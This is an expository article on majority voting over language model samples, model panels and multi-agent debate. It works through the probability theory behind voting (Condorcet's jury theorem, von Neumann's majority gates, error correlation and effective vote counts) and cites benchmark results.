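# Majority voting among language model samples and agents: when more votes help and when they do not

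## How voting among model answers works

Majority voting among language models combines many answers to one question by returning the most frequent answer. A user can ask one model the same question forty times, since its answer can differ between runs, or ask five different models once each. The method needs no extra training or access to the inside of the model, but every vote requires another run.

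### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The pick is a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting known as the temperature controls how random it is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the software draws token i with probability

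pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding. A sample is one answer generated with some randomness.

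Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes two common rules for doing this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Too much randomness makes answers worse. In the tests of *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), models at a temperature of 1.5 struggled with grade-school mathematics. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.

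Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware effects such as the parallel operation of graphics chips, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave users no temperature setting at all. Engineers at the company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), instead blame mainly the changing load on the server, which alters how many requests the machine processes together. Whatever the cause, voting needs more variation than this, because forty runs that nearly always repeat one another are close to a single vote.

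### From a chain of reasoning to a count

Most of the variety comes from the steps a model writes before its answer. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot, for example, a model can write that there were three cars, that two more arrived, and that 3 + 2 = 5, instead of replying only "5". Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or chain of reasoning. Writing them out makes answers much more accurate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model that solved 20.6% of their problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

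Each token in a chain depends on the ones before it, so a different randomly sampled word early on can lead to a different method, or to a mistake that carries through the rest of the solution. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty chains tend to reach different answers. This hypothesis about a model's errors is false for some questions.

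Only the final answers are counted, so they first have to be extracted from the text. Usually the prompt asks the model to end with a fixed phrase, and a short program searches for that phrase. Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". On multiple-choice questions, the program looks for a letter. If it finds none, the experimenter needs a fallback. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tried a second search pattern and then picked an option at random. A random pick is fair for scoring, but in a majority vote it would add a vote that is pure noise.

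Mathematical answers are harder to compare. A half and 0.5 should count as one answer. A program built to read plain numbers may also miss a formula, which is why *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) omits the vote for one set of problems. Essays are harder still, because voting on them would need a rule for deciding when two texts agree.

The example below uses a question from Wang, Wei and colleagues: Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? They print three attempts at it by Google's PaLM model. Samples 1 and 3 follow two of those attempts, sample 2 repeats the mistake PaLM made under greedy decoding, and the other four are invented.

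| Sample | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 40 |
| 3 | 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 − 15, ignoring the first stop | 45 |
| 5 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 40 |
| 6 | 60 − 20 = 40, then 40 − 15 | 25 |
| 7 | 20 + 15, adding the two given distances | 35 |

Of the seven votes, 25 gets three, 40 gets two, and 45 and 35 get one each. The vote returns 25, which is correct. Strictly, this is a plurality, since no answer has more than half the votes, but the literature mostly uses "majority vote" for both. A sample picked at random from this batch would be right only 43% of the time. The vote does better because the four wrong samples are split among three different numbers. If all four had ignored the second stop, 40 would have won by four votes to three.

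Majority voting needs a rule for ties. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores a tie as if one of the tied answers had been picked at random, so a two-way tie that includes the right answer earns half a point. Votes can also be weighted. Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each sample by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This barely changed accuracy, because the model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad chains of reasoning.

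### Who casts the votes

In the bike-trip example, every vote comes from one model. This method, called self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote over their final answers, discarding the reasoning. Because all the samples come from the same network, an error that network has learned can appear in every one of them.

In a mixed panel, several different models each answer once. This can help because models from different developers may have different gaps in their knowledge. But the models also differ in quality, and a plain count gives the weakest model's vote the same weight as the strongest's. A panel can easily do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one, so the comparison that matters is with the best model used alone.

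In the remaining arrangement, several agents (here, models running under their own instructions, often copies of the same model) answer separately, then read each other's answers and usually the reasoning too, and may revise before the vote. There can be several rounds. Sound arguments and persuasive mistakes can both spread through the group this way. Five agents that answer once and then revise twice make fifteen model calls, so a fair test compares them with a vote among fifteen ordinary samples.

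### Voting and coverage

Three of Henry's seven samples gave the right answer. One would have been enough if someone had been there to recognise it. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of questions that meet this easier condition, with at least one correct answer among N samples.

Researchers usually estimate coverage from a pool of more than k samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) count the ways of choosing k samples that are all wrong, divide by the number of ways of choosing any k, and subtract the result from one. Henry's seven samples form 21 possible pairs, and both answers are wrong in 6 of them, so his question contributes 15/21, or about 71%, to pass@2.

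Coverage never falls as samples are added, but the accuracy of a vote can, because the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. Coverage can end up far above the vote's accuracy. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on competition mathematics. Coverage reached 98.44%, while the best method they tried for choosing one answer, from majority voting and learned scoring models, reached 41.41% accuracy. Bay and Yearick used a smaller Llama model with 256 samples per problem and measured 88% coverage and 45% accuracy for the vote.

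Some tasks have a recogniser, such as a proof checker for formal proofs or a test suite for programs, though an incomplete suite will also pass some wrong programs. Most questions have none, so even when coverage is high, the user has no way to pick out the correct answers. High coverage can even be meaningless, since sixteen blind guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time.

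A second model can serve as the missing checker. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score solutions and returned the solution with the highest score. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. They suggest this is probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) grades such methods by how much of the gap between the vote and coverage they close. A method that only matches the vote gets zero, and a perfect recogniser gets one.

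### The tests that recur

Much of the evidence on voting comes from a handful of question sets, or benchmarks.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues published it and set 1,000 of the problems aside for testing.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition mathematics.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each.
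- MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with 12,032 questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave most of them ten options, which cuts the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to 10%.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Its makers kept only questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled outsiders got wrong.

The last one is drawn from a full set of 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the field scored 65% on the full set, while skilled non-experts, who had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, scored 34%.

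The best current models have little room left to improve on these tests. On MMLU they match or exceed the human level, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that on 29 of them the top models scored too close together to separate reliably. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). The top score in September 2026 was 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers.

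Voting can't add much to a model that misses only nine questions, so large gains mostly require weaker models or harder questions. On a test of 198 questions, a gain of two percentage points means about four more correct answers.

### The idea under test

Voting among model answers relies on an idea that John von Neumann worked out for computing machines in the 1950s, that copies of an unreliable part can form a reliable system if their outputs are put to a vote. Each part must be good enough on its own, since a vote among parts that usually fail will usually fail too. The parts must also not fail together. Three copies of a faulty program, given the same input, all produce the same wrong output, and the unanimous vote makes that output look reliable.

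Language models meet these conditions on some questions but not others, and the vote alone doesn't show which. How often do a model's wrong answers scatter, as in Henry's table, and how often do they agree on one number? At how many samples does accuracy stop rising, and when does it fall? Do models from different developers make different enough mistakes for a panel to beat its best member? When agents read each other's answers, do they correct errors or just come to agree? The hardest case is a task of thousands of steps in which one error ruins the result, so voting has to keep the error rate low at every step.

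## What theory predicts when votes are independent

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem about majority voting in 1785. It applies to an odd number of voters, which rules out ties, choosing between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2. The votes are independent, meaning that one voter's success or failure carries no information about another's. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 1.

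Let q = 1 − p be the probability that a voter is wrong, and let C(N, k) be the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. Exactly k of the N voters are right with probability C(N, k) · p^k · q^(N−k). Adding this up over every k greater than N/2 gives the accuracy of the majority:

A(N) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · q^(N−k).

With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

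Suppose now that 2m+1 people have voted and two more arrive. They can change the outcome only if the margin was a single vote and both of them vote against the current winner. If m votes were right and m+1 were wrong, two right votes rescue the decision, which happens with probability C(2m+1, m) · p^m · q^(m+1) · p². If m+1 were right and m were wrong, two wrong votes spoil it, with probability C(2m+1, m) · p^(m+1) · q^m · q². The difference is the gain from two more votes:

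A(2m+3) − A(2m+1) = C(2m+1, m) · (pq)^(m+1) · (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so extra votes help when p is above 1/2 and hurt when it is below. For p = 0.6, one vote is right with probability 0.600. The first extra pair of votes adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which gives 0.648, and the second adds 3 × 0.0576 × 0.2 ≈ 0.035, which gives 0.683. For p = 0.4, the changes have the same size and the opposite sign, so accuracy drops from 0.400 to 0.352 and then to 0.317.

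The gains shrink as votes accumulate. In a large group, each new pair of votes adds about 4p(1 − p) times as much accuracy as the pair before it, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. This factor is 0.36 for p = 0.9, so a few votes capture nearly all of the possible gain. It is 0.96 for p = 0.6, so the gains shrink much more slowly. The number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly with the inverse square of p − 1/2. To reach 95% accuracy, a majority vote needs about 65 votes when p = 0.6 and about 6,800 when p = 0.51.

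In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply a standard bound to votes among model samples, under which the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²). The bound is loose. For 101 votes at p = 0.6, it is about 13%, while the true error rate is about 2%.

### How much a lead is worth

Independent voters with p well above 1/2 still disagree often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel looks divided, which they define as at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel looks divided about 61% of the time.

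The probability that the leading option is right depends on the size of its lead, not on the total number of votes, because votes on opposite sides cancel. If both options were equally likely to be right beforehand and one now leads by d votes, the odds that the leader is right are (p/q)^d to one. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with 14 advisers and p = 0.7. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. If only two advisers are asked and they agree, they are also right 84.5% of the time. This is the reasoning behind systems that keep sampling until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

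The calculation needs p to be known and to be the same on every question. Language models meet neither requirement.

### When a model's votes are independent

One model's samples on one question are drawn separately at random, so they are independent, and each has the same probability p of being right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this description on 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), with up to 30 samples voting. For models that answered before giving any reasoning, it predicted the vote's accuracy to within 0.5 percentage points on average.

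If a question is drawn at random from a benchmark and the model's first sample is right, the model probably has a high p on that question, so its second sample is probably right too. The votes are therefore correlated across the benchmark, even though they are independent on each question.

Condorcet's theorem has the same difficulty with human voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes as a tension between the theorem's two main assumptions, independence and competence. Jurors who hear the same witness are independent only if we hold fixed what the witness told them. But if the witness was a convincing liar, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The competence assumption can therefore be false once we fix the shared circumstances to get independence. The entry concludes that it is untenable to predict perfect accuracy as the number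 of voters grows without limit, and that theorems with this conclusion can be read as arguments against their own premises. Samples from one model are independent on any given question, so the assumption that fails is p > 1/2.

A panel of different models also breaks the assumption that all voters are equally good. Suppose three models vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right with probability 0.792, compared with 0.9 for the best model alone. The vote departs from the best model's answer only when the other two both disagree with it, so voting improves accuracy only if those two outvote its wrong answers more often than its right ones. For this to happen, the product of the two weaker models' odds of being right, p/(1 − p), must exceed the best model's odds. Here the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the best model's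 odds are 9. If the two weaker models were each right with probability 0.8, the product would be 16 and the majority would be right with probability 0.928.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed with p far below 1/2, as long as the correct answer is more likely than any other. After N samples, an answer with probability a has about N × a votes. The most likely answer's lead over any rival grows in proportion to N, but random fluctuations in that lead grow only with the square root of N, so with enough samples the most likely answer is almost certain to win. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument, the law of large numbers, to prove that a vote over samples converges to the model's most likely answer.

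When a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, the effect of voting depends on how its errors are distributed. If it gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, three votes with random tie-breaking are right 34% of the time, and a hundred votes more than 99% of the time. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, three votes are right 22% of the time and a hundred votes almost never. A single wrong answer given 35% of the time is enough to beat the right one as the number of votes grows, even if the other errors are spread out. On a question with ten options, a model that is right barely more than 10% of the time can still reach the right answer with enough votes, if its errors are spread evenly over the other nine.

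For a given p, a vote works best when the wrong answers are all equally likely. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) shows this for electronic gates that output the most common of their inputs. Self-consistency rests on the hypothesis that faulty chains of reasoning tend to reach different answers, which would be close to this case.

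The number of samples a vote needs depends on the gap in probability between the two leading answers. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 25%, it takes about 600 samples for the right answer to be ahead of that rival 95% of the time. With 40 samples, the vote is only a little better than a coin toss at choosing between the two.

Averaged over a benchmark, accuracy therefore starts at the model's average p with one sample and, as votes are added, approaches the share of questions whose most likely answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič state this limit. Chen and colleagues call a question easy for a model if the model's most likely answer is right, and hard if it is wrong. A large vote can be more accurate over the benchmark than one sample only if the share of easy questions exceeds the model's average p.

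### Von Neumann's unreliable gate

Von Neumann studied machines in which both the parts that cast votes and the parts that count them can fail. He lectured on the problem in 1952 and published the lectures in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

Errors can build up over a long computation. One of his examples is a memory cell that copies its own bit at every step, with a small fixed probability of error. If that probability is 1%, the cell has only about a 57% chance of holding the right bit after 100 steps. The machine therefore needs some way to restore the signal as it runs.

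Von Neumann's solution was to run three copies of a circuit and send their outputs to a gate that returns the majority. Suppose each input to the gate is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. (From here to the end of this example p is an error rate.) At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The gate itself also errs, with probability e, and then it outputs the opposite of the majority. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

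f(p) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

In a deep circuit the output of one layer of gates becomes the input of the next, so the question is what happens when we apply f again and again. An error rate of 1/2 always stays where it is, since f(1/2) = 1/2 for every e. At that level the signal has no information left. What matters is whether an error rate slightly below 1/2 moves down or drifts back up, and that depends on the slope of f at 1/2:

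f′(p) = (1 − 2e)(6p − 6p²), so f′(1/2) = (3/2)(1 − 2e).

If the slope is greater than 1, each layer of gates increases the distance from 1/2, and the error rate falls. If the slope is less than 1, the distance shrinks and the signal fades. The slope exceeds 1 exactly when 1 − 2e > 2/3, or equivalently e < 1/6.

The table shows how a signal's error rate changes from an initial 0.30 through four layers of gates, once with e below the threshold and once above it.

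| Gate error e | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.300 | 0.261 | 0.222 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.353 | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.500 |

Even below the threshold, the error rate never reaches zero, because the last gate can always fail. When e is small, the rate settles at about e + 3e². Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and reading the bundle as a whole, which makes the error as small as desired if the bundle is large enough. Repeating the computation and counting the outputs reliably at the end has a similar effect. If the computation as a whole is reliable in the sense of the theory, a majority vote over n repetitions makes the error fall exponentially with n, as *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains.

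The figure of 1/6 applies to gates whose three inputs should agree. Gates that do the computing receive different signals, and one wrong input can make their output wrong. Von Neumann's complete construction therefore needed a much lower gate error, below 0.0073. Each additional layer also roughly tripled the number of gates, so ten layers would multiply it by about 59,000, and he called the procedure impractical. Tan and colleagues report that Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller later found a design that can compute any function at any gate error below 1/6.

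Other designs can tolerate a higher e, but only up to a limit. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through a limit that William Evans and Leonard Schulman derived from the information lost at each gate. If gates have three inputs and e is above about 0.21, no circuit can reliably compute a function of many inputs. With 100 inputs, such a circuit's output would be wrong at least 44% of the time in the worst case.

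### What carries over to language models

In von Neumann's setting, the gate must err less than one time in six, but the signals it receives need only be wrong less than half the time. In a vote among language model samples, the model supplies the signals and a short program counts them. The program practically never miscounts, so the gate's error rate e is close to zero and the 1/6 limit doesn't apply. The limit would become relevant if a language model did the counting, for example by reading several essays and reporting the view that most of them share.

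If votes are counted without error, voting in layers has no advantage over a single vote. Nine samples, each with a 60% chance of being right, reach 73.3% accuracy in a single majority vote. Splitting them into three groups of three and then voting among the three winners gives only 71.6%.

The threshold on the signals does carry over. With two possible answers, the model must be right more than half the time, and with more answers, the right one must be more likely than each wrong one. Tan and colleagues derive the same condition for gates with v possible outputs whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Three-input gates tolerate an error rate of (v − 1)/(v(v + 1)), which is 1/6 for two outputs and about 0.13 for five. The rate is lower for five because three votes over many values often all differ. As the number of inputs grows, the tolerable rate approaches (v − 1)/v, or 80%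 for five outputs, at which point the right output is no more likely than any wrong one.

A gate has the same error rate every time it operates, but a model's error rate depends on the question, so the threshold applies to each question separately. Two models can both average 90% accuracy and respond differently to voting. If one has p = 0.9 on every two-answer question, a majority vote over five samples raises its accuracy to 99.1%. If the other is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, no number of votes changes its accuracy. We therefore can't tell from average accuracy alone whether a model's error rate is below von Neumann's threshold on each question.

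A faulty gate is also easier to correct for than a faulty language model. Von Neumann observed that a part that fails more than half the time can serve as a reliable part with the opposite function, so he could assume error rates below 1/2 without loss of generality. Doing the same with a language model would require knowing which questions are hard. Even then, rejecting the winning answer wouldn't identify the right one if there were more than two possible answers.

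Von Neumann assumed that each part fails independently of the other parts and of the state of the machine, but he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that failures depend on both.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

On a set that mixes easy and hard questions, extra votes raise accuracy on the easy ones and lower it on the hard ones. Overall accuracy can change direction as votes are added, because the two effects happen at different speeds. In the following example, every question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

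| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.317 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.290 | 0.628 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.267 | 0.623 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and then levels off, because p is far from 1/2. On the hard questions p is close to 1/2, so accuracy falls slowly and continues to fall long after the gains on the easy ones have ended. Overall accuracy peaks at five votes, and at 17 votes it drops below 0.600, which is worse than a single sample.

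The formula for two more votes gives the exact conditions. Let a share α of the questions be easy, with probability p₁ > 1/2 of a right answer, and let the rest be hard, with p₂ < 1/2. Write q₁ and q₂ for the matching error probabilities. Going from 2m+1 to 2m+3 votes raises the accuracy of the whole set exactly when

α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁q₁)^(m+1) > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂q₂)^(m+1).

In the example, the ratio of the left side to the right side is 3 × (2/3)^(m+1). This ratio is 2 for the step from one vote to three and 1.33 for the step from three to five. It then falls below 1, to 0.89 for the step from five to seven and 0.59 for the step from seven to nine, so those two steps lower accuracy.

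In general the ratio falls with more votes if p₁q₁ is smaller than p₂q₂. That is the case when p₁ is further from 1/2 than p₂ is, or equivalently when p₁ + p₂ > 1. Whether the first step helps depends on how α compares with a critical share:

α* = (1 − 2p₂)p₂q₂ / [(1 − 2p₂)p₂q₂ + (2p₁ − 1)p₁q₁].

Combining the two conditions gives four patterns.

| | α above α* | α below α* |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ > 1 | rises, then falls | falls throughout |
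| p₁ + p₂ < 1 | rises throughout | falls, then rises |

In the example, p₁ + p₂ = 1.2 and α* = 1/3. The easy share is 1/2, which is above α*, so accuracy rises and then falls. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the pattern reverses. Accuracy falls from 0.400 with one vote to 0.370 with five and then climbs towards 0.5, so someone who tested only three or five votes would wrongly conclude that voting doesn't help.

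Chen and colleagues developed this two-level model and observed the rise and fall in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But the condition on α in their Theorem 2 is wrong. As printed, the theorem predicts a rise and fall when α is below the critical share and a steady rise when α is above it. The example above would then rise steadily, which is impossible because it starts at 0.600 and ends at 0.500. The error comes from a step in the proof that treats p₁q₁ as larger than p₂q₂ when p₁ + p₂ > 1, though it is smaller.

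Their formula for the best number of votes is correct:

K* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂q₂ / (p₁q₁)].

The formula applies when accuracy rises and then falls, and the best number of votes is the odd number nearest to K*. In the example, K* = 2 · ln 3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.4, which gives five votes. The formula also confirms the misprint. If α were below the critical share, K* would always be less than 2, but Chen and colleagues found that the best number of votes for their simulated question sets was as high as 30. That maximum occurred with 60% easy questions, p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.4, where the chance of a correct vote is close to one half for both easy and hard questions.

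Real benchmarks contain questions with many different probabilities, but the gain formula still provides a simple test for two-answer questions. A question with p = 0.5 + x gains as much accuracy from each extra pair of votes as a question with p = 0.5 − x loses. If, for every x > 0, the set has at least as many questions at 0.5 + x as at 0.5 − x, more votes never lower its accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised jury theorem based on this condition, in which accuracy rises towards a limit below 1. The set with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 fails the test because it has no questions at 0.6 to offset those at 0.4.

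Checking the condition or calculating K* requires estimates of p for a sample of questions with known answers. A user who assumes that every question is easy can trust the votes too much. If p were 0.8 throughout, a unanimous vote of five samples would be right 99.9% of the time. In the half-and-half set, it is right only 81% of the time, because some unanimous votes come from hard questions.

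## What theory predicts when errors are shared

### Two sources of correlation

To measure error correlation, researchers give two voters the same questions and count how often both are wrong. The correlation r is 0 if the voters fail together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. A high r can mean that the questions differ in difficulty or that the voters share a mistaken belief, and it isn't possible to tell which from r alone.

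Within a single model, only uneven difficulty is at work, because the samples are independent on any given question. Let pᵢ be the probability that a sample is right on question i, and p the average of pᵢ over all questions. Two samples are both right on question i with probability pᵢ². Across the whole set, their covariance is therefore the average of pᵢ² minus p², which is the variance of pᵢ. Dividing by the variance of a single right-or-wrong vote gives

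r = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)).

Fortuna and Bertalanič take this formula from work on juries by Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992). The two models described earlier, which both average 90%, have the extreme values of r. The model with pᵢ = 0.9 on every question has r = 0, and the model that is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest has r = 1.

Draws from two different models are also independent on any given question. Their votes are correlated across a set of questions because their success rates rise and fall together. Difficulty again explains some of this correlation, since most models make mistakes on long calculations. But two models can also have learned the same false fact or faulty shortcut, and so fail together on questions that are no harder than the rest.

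Suppose two models answer 100 questions of the same kind, and each is consistently wrong on 20 of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 15, the correlation between their errors is r = (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16 ≈ 0.69. Repeated samples from either model would have r = 1, so even this second model adds information that more samples from the first would not.

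*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives the example of a medical exam question about whether material moves along a nerve fibre in both directions, which it does. Four models from four developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right by three votes to one. A panel of OpenAI models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong because most of them made the same mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases with a hidden switch. When the switch is on for a question, many agents become much more likely to give the same wrong answer.

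A mistake in the answer key looks like a shared error, since every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. In a set of estimation problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found implausible reference values for 27% of the items. When they dropped those items, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

The correlation r also doesn't account for which wrong answer each voter gave. Two models that give different wrong answers to a question raise r as much as two that give the same wrong answer, but only two that give the same wrong answer can outvote a third model that is right.

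### The effective number of votes

Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. To put a figure on this, take k voters who are each right with probability p, where every pair has correlation r. Each vote has variance p(1 − p). There are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of voters, and each contributes a covariance of r · p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of votes that are correct:

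p(1 − p) · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With n independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) used the same correction for surveys that question people in clusters, such as members of one household. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. If r = 0.5, nine votes have an effective number of 1.8, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 2. For the 13 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, r ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 samples had an effective number of only 1.1 to 1.5.

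The formula describes the variance of the vote count, so it does not imply that a majority vote of those 30 samples is as accurate as one or two independent votes. In the earlier set of two-answer questions, for example, the model is right with probability 0.8 on half and 0.4 on the other half. The variance of pᵢ is 0.04 and p is 0.6, so r = 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. As samples are added, the effective number rises steadily from 1 towards 6, but the accuracy of the vote rises only from 60% to 63% and then falls towards 50%.

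More samples remove the random variation within each question but leave the variation between questions, p(1 − p)r, so the vote is wrong only on the hard questions.

### A limit on the gain from voting

Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, on yes-or-no questions, the correlation limits the change in accuracy from unlimited voting to 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

1. With unlimited votes, accuracy on question i moves from pᵢ to 1 if pᵢ is above 1/2 and to 0 if it is below, so it changes by the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. The larger of the two is at least 1/2, so the smaller is at most 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
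2. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions is p(1 − p) − Var(pᵢ), which equals p(1 − p)(1 − r) by the formula for r.

Voting can therefore raise or lower the accuracy of a model with p = 0.7 and r = 0.8 by at most 8.4 percentage points, however many samples are drawn. The bound is often loose. For the set with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, it allows a change of 40 points in either direction, but voting lowers accuracy by only 10 points.

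With more than two possible answers, the bound can fail. If a model is right 30% of the time on every question and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, as in the earlier example, r is 0 and the bound is 42 points, but an unlimited number of votes would raise accuracy by 70. Fortuna and Bertalanič's benchmarks were not limited to yes-or-no questions, but the gains stayed within the bound for all 65 combinations of model and task, and averaged only 11% to 21% of it.

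### When all voters fail together

To see how a small amount of shared failure affects a vote, suppose that all voters are wrong on the same 5% of questions, and that each errs independently with probability 0.2 on the other 95%. Each voter's overall error rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%. The success rate pᵢ is 0 on 5% of questions and 0.8 on the rest, so its variance is 0.0304 and r = 0.0304/(0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 0.17.

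The table compares the majority's error rate with that of independent voters who are also wrong 24% of the time.

| Votes | Common failure on 5% of questions | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| 21 | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Limit | 5.0% | 0.0% |

With three votes the difference is hardly noticeable, because ordinary errors still make up most of the total. With nine votes the error rate is 6.9%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the common failures, which more votes cannot remove. With 21 votes the error rate is eleven times what it would be if errors were independent.

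The effective number of votes is a poor guide here too, this time because it understates the accuracy of the majority. Nine votes with r = 0.17 have an effective number of about 3.9, but their majority errs on only 6.9% of questions, compared with 9.3% for five independent votes.

Common failures can also make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one. On yes-or-no questions, all nine voters are right with probability 0.95 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 12.8% and all wrong with probability 5.0%. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong 28% of the time, more often than a single voter. A seven-to-two split can occur only when there is no common failure, and the odds that the majority is right are then 4⁵, or 1,024, to one.

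### The co-failure ceiling

The 5% in this example is close to the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every voter gets wrong. If a share c of questions causes a common failure and each of m voters errs with probability e on the rest, the co-failure rate is c + (1 − c)eᵐ. In the example, it is 5.8% for three voters and 5.0% for nine.

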